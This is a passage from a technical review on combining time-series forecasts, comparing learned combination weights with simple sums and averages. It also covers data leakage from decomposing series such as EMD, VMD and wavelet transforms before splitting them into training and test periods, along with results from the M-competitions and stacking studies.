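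The gain from learned weights was also largest where the components did not sum exactly to the original series. The regression's error was 27 per cent below the plain sum's with EEMD, 16 per cent below with EMD and 17 per cent below with CEEMDAN. EEMD leaves some noise in the modes, which a regression can partly correct for but a plain sum cannot. Zhu and colleagues kept five components, and if these left out part of the series, the regression could have made up for that too. Neither correction addresses errors in the sub-models' forecasts.

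A more serious problem is that Zhu and colleagues joined each stretch of input to the traffic that followed it, decomposed the two together, and then separated the results into past and future. The inputs therefore contained information about the values to be forecast. This procedure cannot be used for live forecasting, because the decomposition needs the future traffic.

In *Ensemble streamflow forecasting based on variational mode decomposition*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used 6,574 daily river-flow measurements from a station on the Han River in China. They split the measurements with VMD, forecast each mode with an LSTM, and then either added the forecasts or merged them with gradient-boosted trees, which are also a nonlinear combiner. On the last 10 per cent of the record, about 657 days, the trees had a lower error than the plain sum, and their forecasts explained 98.9 per cent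 of the variance.

Sun and colleagues argue that adding forecasts accumulates their errors, and that a trained model can avoid this. Their design could not test that argument, because they trained the trees on the actual modes and river flow. These modes add up to the flow, apart from what VMD leaves out, so the trees could learn to add them and restore the missing part, but the training data contained no forecast errors to correct. Sun and colleagues also decomposed the whole record before setting the test period aside.

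Other work on decomposition-ensembles gives only indirect evidence. *A novel decomposed-ensemble time series forecasting framework* (2023) concludes that nonlinear merging improves forecasts further, but warns that a separately trained merging network could give divergent results. In *Simple vs Complex*, Fazzini, La Tona and colleagues (2026) compared nine neural networks as sub-models on artificial modes and on the slowest VMD mode of a passenger ship's electricity use. On the ship's data, a plain feed-forward network had an average normalized error of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for the best of the much more complex transformers. They left learned merging of the modes to future work.

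### How future values get into the components

*Data leakage* means building a forecast with information that would not have been available at the time. Hewamalage and colleagues list mode decomposition as one cause. If a forecaster decomposes the whole series and then splits the components into training and test periods, the components in both periods depend on later data. In EMD, the smooth curve at any date depends on the next peak and trough. VMD uses the frequencies of the whole series at once.

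A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Let y be random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Its past contains no information about its future, so the best forecast is always zero, with an MSE of 1. Now split y into a smooth component and a remainder:

x₁ₜ = (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁)/3

x₂ₜ = yₜ − x₁ₜ.

Today's smooth component is computed partly from tomorrow's value. Suppose that each sub-model forecasts its component from that component's latest value. The best such forecasts are f₁ = (2/3)x₁ₜ and f₂ = −(2/3)x₂ₜ. In a test on these components, the plain sum of the forecasts has an MSE of 0.56, so it appears to predict 44 per cent of the variance of pure noise. A linear combiner with weights of 1.5 and 0.75 lowers the MSE to 0.50.

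A learned combiner exploits the leak more fully because both components contain a trace of tomorrow's value, and the training data reveal which weights extract the most from them. With yesterday's components as extra inputs, the combiner could recover tomorrow's value exactly, since

yₜ₊₁ = 2x₁ₜ − x₂ₜ − x₁ₜ₋₁ − x₂ₜ₋₁.

A neural network that receives several past values of every mode can find relationships like this one.

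In live use, tomorrow's value is not available, so today's smooth component can only be the average of yesterday's and today's values, (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ)/2. The table shows the effect on the MSE.

| Situation | Plain sum | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on components that contain later values | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The same models in live use | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| Trained and used on components without later values | 1.25 | 1.00 |

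In the leaky test, the learned combiner looks 10 per cent better than the plain sum, but in live use its MSE is 13 per cent higher. Both are much worse than always forecasting zero.

The second row can also apply when no test data reach the models in advance. Suppose a forecaster decomposes only the training period, trains the models on the resulting components, and then recomputes the components at each date in the test period. Within the training period, the components still contain later training values, so the models learn relationships that disappear at the end of the series, where every real forecast starts.

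In the third row, the forecaster computes every component, in both training and testing, using only data up to that component's date. The plain sum still does worse than forecasting zero. Successive averages share a value, so each component looks predictable from its own past, although the total is not. With plenty of data, a learned combiner gives both component forecasts a weight of zero because neither helps. Learned weights can therefore be useful for statistical components, but the evidence has to come from tests that compute the components without later data.

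Nikseresht, in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proved that leakage is unavoidable when a forecaster applies the popular *empirical wavelet transform* to a whole series. The transform divides the series' frequency spectrum into bands, with boundaries midway between the largest peaks, and uses a filter to extract one mode from each band. Each value of a mode is a weighted sum of the series' values before, at and after the same date.

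The proof uses the symmetry of the filter, which gives a value τ periods ahead the same weight as a value τ periods back. If it gave no weight to any later value, it would give none to any earlier value either. Each mode would then be the original series multiplied by a constant, and multiplying by a constant can't separate slow movements from fast ones. So some later values must have a nonzero weight. The result covers any empirical wavelet transform with two or more modes and sufficiently narrow transitions between the bands, but not EMD or VMD, which leak for the reasons given above. Nikseresht also proved that, under the same condition on the transitions, the modes add up exactly to the series.

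In *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, Niyogi (2023) showed the effect on India's summer monsoon rainfall for each year from 1871 to 2022. He decomposed the record up to 1901, then up to 1902 and up to 1903. Each added year visibly changed one of the components for earlier years. He cites 15 published studies that decomposed their whole series once, before splitting it.

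### Decomposing again at each forecast date

The remedy is *walk-forward decomposition*, in which the forecaster decomposes only the data up to the forecast date, makes the forecast, and repeats the decomposition when the next value arrives. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a study of electricity demand, describes this method and two alternatives. One is to decompose only the short window of recent values that the model uses as input. The other is to extend the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it, so that the algorithm has values beyond the last date.

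*VMDNet* (2025), another method for electricity demand, follows the short-window approach. It applies VMD separately to each input window, in both training and testing, and trains the model to forecast the original series. Each window ends at its own forecast date, so the training inputs have the same distortions at the end as those used in live forecasting. This requires one decomposition per window, possibly thousands in total, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that such recalculation can take a lot of computation.

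Niyogi builds the training components from the last values of successive decompositions. He decomposes the rainfall series up to 1901 and keeps only each component's value for 1901, then decomposes the series up to 1902 and keeps only the values for 1902, and so on. Later data cannot change these values. The components for a given year still add up to that year's rainfall, so a forecaster may use them only to predict later years.

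Nikseresht fixes the boundaries between the frequency bands using the training data, so that each mode keeps the same meaning, and then recomputes the modes at every forecast date. He proves that if scaling and model fitting also use only the training data, each forecast depends only on information available at the time. A single network takes the modes and the original series together, so there are no component forecasts to combine. This resembles Hendry and Hubrich's method of putting component data into a model of the total.

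No study described here ran the same models with and without leakage, so the size of the effect can only be estimated from looser comparisons. Niyogi compares two earlier studies of monsoon rainfall, using a score of one minus the MSE divided by the variance, which is zero for a forecast that always equals the mean. The study that decomposed the record a single time scored 0.82 for 1991–2002, and the one that repeated the decomposition every year scored 0.75 for 1971–2014. The second study's MSE was therefore 39 per cent higher relative to the variance, but the two also differ in test period and algorithm.

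Even the clean score is surprisingly high, because Niyogi found almost no correlation between one year's rainfall and the next, so a linear forecast from past rainfall would score close to zero. His method scored 0.86 in the test period and 0.95 in a walk-forward test. Nonlinear patterns could in principle explain such scores, but the scores need independent confirmation.

The gains from decomposition tend to be much smaller in studies that avoid leakage. In Nikseresht's tests on monthly tourist arrivals in Hong Kong from five markets, adding the modes lowered the error in all 30 comparisons, by 3 to 11 per cent and 7 per cent on average. There is reason to be cautious about these figures too, because the test covered only 17 months and the full method's typical error one month ahead was under 1 per cent of arrivals, about a tenth of the error in an earlier study of similar markets over different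 months. Jędrzejewski and colleagues, who recomputed their split of electricity prices every day, reduced the absolute error by 2 to 15 per cent. In the leaky Melbourne tests, by contrast, the average error of EMD with a plain sum was 41 per cent lower than that of a single LSTM.

Wang, Li and Wang (2023) report a gain of similar size in *A New Forecasting Approach for Oil Price Using the Recursive Decomposition–Reconstruction–Ensemble Method*. They decomposed 627 weekly oil prices before splitting them into 418 for training and 209 for testing, then added up the component forecasts. For West Texas Intermediate, the root mean squared error was 0.49 dollars, 44 per cent below the best single model's 0.86. Exponential smoothing, which for such a series probably comes close to repeating last week's price, had an error of 2.58 dollars. An error less than a fifth as large would be extraordinary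 in a market this hard to predict. Leakage from decomposing before the split can't be the whole explanation, because the best single model used no decomposition and was also far more accurate than exponential smoothing.

Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing every method with a forecast that repeats the last value. This comparison helps expose results that are too good to be true. A forecaster can also run the complete procedure, from decomposition to merging, on random noise of the same length as the real series. If the test MSE is clearly below the variance of the noise, later values are getting into the forecasts.

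## When have learned weights beaten simple rules in large comparisons?

Learned weights have beaten simple rules most clearly when researchers estimated the weights from many series at once or kept them close to the simple rule. With only a short record of a single quantity, simple rules have usually been more accurate. Nearly all the large comparisons combine rival forecasts of the same quantity, so their simple rule is the mean or median of those forecasts, not the plain sum of component forecasts.

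As shown earlier, estimating each free weight adds about as much error for components as for rival forecasts, but the possible gain from learning weights differs. The average of rivals is usually close to the best combination, within 5 per cent in most of Elliott and Liao's cases. The plain sum of components can be the best combination or far from it. In Nguyen and colleagues' second hidden-factor experiment, its MSE was 40 per cent above the minimum.

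### From the first M-competition to the fourth

The M-competition, published in 1982 by Spyros Makridakis and his co-authors, tested forecasting methods on 1,001 series. According to Wang and colleagues, the simple average of several methods beat the individual methods. In his 1989 literature review, Robert Clemen found that averages often did better than more refined combinations, and asked why. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in their 2004 study of output growth in seven developed countries. The best methods in that study included the simple average and others that adapted little to past data, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019).

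Genre and colleagues (2013) combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found few methods that beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment. *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers and concluded that complexity reduced accuracy in most cases.

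The M4 competition of 2018, with 100,000 series, gave a more mixed result. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts. But a method with learned weights, by Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues, came second overall. They held back the end of each series, forecast it with nine standard methods, and trained gradient-boosted trees to weight the methods based on features of the series, such as its length and the strength of its trend. A new series therefore gets weights that worked for similar series, even if its own record is short.

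The simple average was almost the worst rule in one large test on M3, an earlier competition with 3,003 series. Cheng, Wu and Xu (2019), in *Evaluation Study of Linear Combination Technique for SVM related Time Series Forecasting*, fitted many support vector regressions to each series, kept the eight with the lowest error on the training data, and combined their forecasts in eight ways. The table shows the average root mean squared error for four of these rules. The "bias-corrected" rule subtracts each forecast's average error and sets the weights from the error covariances.

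| Series | Simple average | Median | Weights from past MSE | Bias-corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly (645) | 325.8 | 323.7 | 219.1 | 116.4 |
| Quarterly (756) | 211.2 | 211.0 | 165.1 | 144.5 |
| Monthly (1,428) | 399.7 | 410.3 | 299.3 | 247.6 |
| Other (174) | 118.0 | 121.5 | 98.2 | 104.5 |

The median, which a few extreme forecasts barely affect, did about as badly as the averages, so most of the eight forecasts must have been poor. This can happen when a researcher selects flexible models by their fit to the training data.

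The gains are suspiciously large, however. On the yearly series, the bias-corrected weights cut the error by 64 per cent. Cheng and colleagues do not say which data they used to estimate the weights, and they describe no validation period between training and testing. If they estimated the weights and the bias on the six test years, a gain of this size would be unsurprising. The study does show that the accuracy of an average depends on the forecasts in it, but it isn't reliable evidence for learned weights.

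### Stacking on 50 datasets

*Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, November 2025) provides the strongest evidence for learned weights. The study compared 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 series. It used 11 forecasting models, including exponential smoothing, neural networks, gradient-boosted trees and a model pretrained on other series. The researchers tested on the last forecast horizon of each series and learned the weights from out-of-sample forecasts for the five horizons before it.

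Of the 33 methods, 18 were linear models. They differed in how far the weights could vary between series, horizons and quantiles, and in how strongly a penalty constrained the weights. Four were nonlinear, mostly based on trees. Others chose the single best model, weighted each model by its past accuracy, or built an average by repeatedly adding whichever forecast most reduced the error, sometimes more than once.

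The two most elaborate methods added another layer. In *multi-layer stacking*, 14 combiners learn from the first four validation windows and forecast the fifth. A greedy average learns weights for the combiners from those forecasts, and the combiners are then refitted on all five windows.

The table gives the average error relative to the median of the rival forecasts, so a value below one means a smaller error than the median's. The first column shows results for forecasts of nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The second shows the absolute error of point forecasts. The third shows the quantile results without the five strongest models.

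| Method | Quantiles, 11 models | Point forecasts, 11 models | Quantiles, 6 weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single best model in validation | 1.001 | 1.026 | 1.058 |
| Weights from past accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Greedy average | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Linear model | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.002 |
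| Best combiner in validation | 0.973 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.947 |

Learned linear weights beat the median by about 5 per cent for quantiles and 2.5 per cent for point forecasts. The ratings that Bosch and colleagues report imply that the linear model won on roughly 78 per cent of the datasets for quantiles and 72 per cent for point forecasts. Each row shows the variant with the best average rank in the test, which favours the linear group because it has 18 variants and the simple averages have only two. Selection among similar variants probably explains only part of the gap.

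The nonlinear combiners did worse than the median on average, even with this much data. But they were the best on a few datasets, and multi-layer stacking often gave weight to one of them, a tree model. Multi-layer stacking was the best method on 20 datasets for quantiles and 17 for point forecasts. It had trouble on 11 datasets where the combiners' accuracy varied widely. Bosch and colleagues suggest that a single validation window may have been too little data for its last layer.

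The gains are not much larger than those that Elliott and Liao calculated, since a 2.5 per cent cut in absolute error corresponds to about 5 per cent in MSE. The difference is in how much error comes from estimating the weights. The datasets contain 1,800 series on average, so five validation windows give about 9,000 combinations of series and window. If all the series in a dataset share one set of 11 weights, estimating them adds very little error, even after allowing for forecast errors that are correlated across series.

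Forecasters could pool data in the same way across many similar totals, such as those for 1,000 products that each have a trend and a seasonal component, but not when they are forecasting only one country's inflation.

Bosch and colleagues also varied the number of validation windows from one to five. With two windows, multi-layer stacking was already the most accurate method, followed by the linear model. The nonlinear model gained the most from extra windows. Choosing a single model worked best with one window, which suggests that older windows were a poorer guide to the test period.

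These results do not cover short series, because Bosch and colleagues dropped every series with fewer than eight forecast horizons of data. They used one horizon for testing and five for validation, which left at least two for the first fit of the models. Under this rule, a 12-month forecast needs 96 months of data, and a six-year forecast from yearly data needs 48 years. Much of the older evidence for the simple average comes from shorter series.

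### Adaptation and improvement

Whether learned weights can help also depends on how the rival forecasts differ. Qian and colleagues distinguish *combining for adaptation*, where one forecast is already about as good as any combination, from *combining for improvement*, where the best combination clearly beats every individual forecast.

Suppose y equals x plus noise, where x and the noise each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A forecast that uses x has an MSE of 1, and one that always gives the historical mean has an MSE of 2. Their average has an MSE of 1.25, but the best weights are one on the first forecast and zero on the second. This is combining for adaptation, where the task is to find the good forecast.

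Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂ + noise, where the three terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. One forecast uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. Each has an MSE of 2, and their average has an MSE of 1.5. Equal weights are best if the weights must sum to 1. Without that restriction, the best combination is the plain sum, with a weight of 1 on each forecast, and the MSE falls to 1. The plain sum is best because each forecast, though meant to predict y, in effect predicts one of its components.

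When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of ρ, a forecast based on x₁ alone already includes part of the effect of x₂, so adding the forecasts counts the shared part twice. The best weight on each is then

1/(1 + ρ).

The weight on each forecast is 1 when the predictors are unrelated, 0.67 when ρ is 0.5, and close to 0.5 when they are nearly identical. The plain sum and the equal-weight average are therefore the two extremes of the same formula, and the weight moves from the first toward the second as the forecasts share more information.

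Learning the best weights adds more unavoidable error than learning which single forecast is best. With K competing forecasts and T periods, the added error is roughly proportional to K log(1 + T/K)/T for the best non-negative weights that sum to one (when T is larger than K²), and to log(K)/T for the best single forecast. For ten forecasts and 200 periods, the first expression is about 13 times the second.

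Qian and colleagues therefore recommend combining in two stages. The first computes three combined forecasts: the simple average, a regression combination, and AFTER, which shrinks each forecast's weight exponentially as its squared errors accumulate. The second applies AFTER to those three forecasts. They tested this on the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 13 or 14 forecasters for 1968–90 and 19 for 2000–13. They used the first 20 quarters of each period to set the initial weights. The table shows the MSE relative to the simple average, averaged over forecasts one to four quarters ahead, for one of two ways of filling in missing forecasts.

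| Period and variable | Regression weights | AFTER | Two-stage AFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–90, inflation | 1.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1968–90, GDP growth | 1.64 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1968–90, unemployment | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2000–13, inflation | 5.70 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| 2000–13, GDP growth | 6.55 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 2000–13, unemployment | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The regression did so badly because it began with 19 forecasts and 20 quarters of data, and the estimation formula gives an infinite expected error for those numbers. In these six cases, the two-stage method was never more than 2 per cent worse than the simple average, and it kept nearly all of the gains, which were as large as 10 per cent.

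Qian and colleagues also argue that the average looks more robust than it is because researchers discard poor forecasts before combining the rest. In one simulation they built 20 regression models of different sizes and combined only the best. When they kept the top 10 per cent, AFTER and the average were about equally accurate. When they kept the top 80 per cent, AFTER's MSE was 3 to 6 per cent lower than the average's, while the MSE of the regression weights was 14 to 16 per cent higher than the average's. Screening is a form of learning from data, so averaging screened forecasts still involves estimation. Researchers may also be more likely to report cases where a simple rule beats a sophisticated one, because such results are surprising.

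### Small corrections to the average

If the equal-weight average is nearly right, a combiner can start from it and learn only a correction. Lee and Lee do this for rivals in much the way that a regression of the plain sum's error does for components. Let f̄ be the average of N forecasts and let dᵢ = fᵢ − f̄ be the deviation of forecast i from it. They estimate

y − f̄ = β₁d₁ + … + β_N d_N + e

with a penalty or a stopping rule that keeps most of the corrections small or zero. One version, called boosting, starts with no correction. At each step it finds the deviation that most reduces the remaining error and adds a thousandth of its estimated effect, for at most 3,000 steps.

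The test used five monthly American series from 1960 to 2019 and 119 forecasts of each series, each based on a single economic variable. Each model was fitted on 120 months and the weights on the next 480, leaving the last 120 months for testing. The table shows the MSE relative to the simple average.

| Series | Boosting, 1 month ahead | Boosting, 2 months | Boosting, 3 months | Unpenalized regression, 1 month |
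|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 0.961 | 1.014 | 1.000 | 1.631 |
| Consumer price index | 0.883 | 0.929 | 1.005 | 2.064 |
| Consumption price index | 0.866 | 0.932 | 1.014 | 1.516 |
| Industrial production | 0.985 | 1.086 | 0.961 | 1.539 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.877 | 0.877 | 0.948 | 1.175 |

One month ahead, the corrections lowered the MSE by 12 to 13 per cent for the two price series and unemployment. Three months ahead, the gains for prices had disappeared. Gradient-boosted trees applied to all the forecasts gained at most 6 per cent one month ahead and, for income, did 11 per cent worse than the average.

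The unpenalized regression had to estimate 119 weights from 480 months of data. The estimation formula implies an MSE about 33 per cent above that of the best weights, but the regression was 52 to 106 per cent worse than the average on four of the five series. Changing relationships over those 40 years are one likely reason it did so badly. The data were enough to support a cautious correction, but not to estimate unpenalized weights well.

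A neural network trained on simulated series barely improved on an equal-weight average when tested on real data. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, generated the series by mixing an exponential-smoothing process with an ARIMA process driven by the same random shocks, using a mixing weight drawn uniformly between zero and one. They trained the network to forecast these mixtures directly, with no separate step for estimating weights. The equal-weight average combined the forecasts of two networks, one trained on each kind of process.

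| Dataset | Series on which the network beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| M4, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4, quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1, yearly | 48.2% |
| M1, quarterly | 54.9% |

Montero-Manso and Scharth think these results fit the usual explanation of the puzzle, which is estimation error. Their simulated series had at most 64 observations, which probably contain little information about the mixing weight. If so, the best forecast stays close to an even mixture. The share of series won does not measure the size of the wins and losses, so the network could still have a useful advantage in average error.

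### Weights that follow recent performance

A rival forecast may be useful only at certain times. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined three forecasts of British monthly inflation. The first came from a seasonal ARIMA model that used only past inflation. The second came from boosted trees that used 36 economic and financial series. The third came from the same kind of trees, using statistics on individual price changes drawn from about 90,000 price quotes a month.

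Their combiner, called Fixed Share, updates the weight on each forecast whenever a new inflation figure arrives:

new weight ∝ [0.98 × old weight + 0.02/3] × exp(−0.5 × absolute error).

The three weights are then rescaled to sum to one. If the weights start equal, errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 percentage points would change them to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. If one forecast's error were 0.2 points smaller than another's every month, its weight relative to the other would double in about seven months. The term 0.02/3 keeps every weight above zero, so a forecast that has done badly for years can regain weight quickly.

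For a forecast h months ahead, the latest errors come from forecasts made h months ago. The method allows for this delay by moving the weights further toward one third each. At 24 months, it splits 38 per cent of the total weight equally, regardless of past errors.

From 2015 to 2019, the forecast from price quotes was less accurate than the ARIMA model at all 24 horizons, and the combination's mean absolute error differed from the ARIMA model's by 1.2 per cent on average. From 2020 to 2024, the price-quote forecast beat the ARIMA model at 23 horizons, and the combination beat it at all 24, by 16 per cent on average. Between the two periods, the average weight on the price-quote forecast rose from 0.21 to 0.41 for forecasts six months ahead. At 12 months it rose from 0.32 to 0.36, staying close to an equal weight.

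Most of the 16 per cent gain came without the price quotes, since a combination of the other two forecasts was only 2.9 per cent less accurate than the full one after 2020. Chen and colleagues mainly compare their combination with the ARIMA model and with this smaller combination, so their results do not show how much changing weights improve on equal ones. They do show that combining forecasts worked better than pooling their inputs in one model. A single tree model given all the predictors had an average error about 20 percentage points higher than the combination's before 2020 and 4 points higher afterwards.

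The weights use only information available at the time, but Chen and colleagues chose which forecasts to combine using data up to November 2024. They included a forecast only if it significantly outperformed the others, either on average or during some stretch of six to twelve months. The high inflation after 2020 therefore helped the price-quote forecast qualify, and a forecaster in 2019 might have left it out.

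A simulation by Qian and colleagues supports using only recent errors for simple weighting rules but not for regressions. They generated series of 150 periods whose dynamics changed at periods 50 and 100, and combined forecasts from six autoregressions. AFTER's MSE was 5 per cent above the average's when it used the whole record and 5 per cent below when it used only the last 20 periods. The same change raised the MSE of regression weights from 3 per cent above the average's to 64 per cent above.

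### Gains that tests cannot detect

Some studies may have missed gains from learned weights because their statistical tests were too weak. Suppose equal weights on two competing forecasts give an MSE 5 per cent above that of the best weights. Estimating the one free weight then gives a lower expected MSE than equal weights once there are about 22 periods of data to estimate it from. But if errors are normal, a standard one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 500 test periods, or more than 40 years of monthly forecasts, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. This is true even if the forecaster knows the best weights.

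Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, identify a more specific fault in such tests. Most combinations first fit each model on its own, then estimate the weights with the models held fixed. Frazier and colleagues prove that the usual tests have no *local power* in this case, meaning that if the best weights differ slightly from equal weights, the tests are no more likely to detect a difference than if there were none. The tests also fail to keep false alarms at the stated rate. Their simulations, which extend Smith and Wallis's, show that a test can need a large sample to favour the optimal weights even when these are very different from equal weights.

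They propose estimating the models' parameters and the weights in one step, choosing them all to minimise the error of the combined forecast. Each model's parameters then adjust to what the other models already capture. The low power disappeared when they repeated the simulations with one-step combinations. For daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, a one-step combination of probability forecasts was also more accurate than two-step ones. The method requires access to the models, so it can't be applied to survey forecasts.

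Weak tests can explain why few studies find a significant gain from learned weights, but not why learned weights often have a larger measured error than simple rules, as the regressions did in Lee and Lee's data and in the survey of forecasters.
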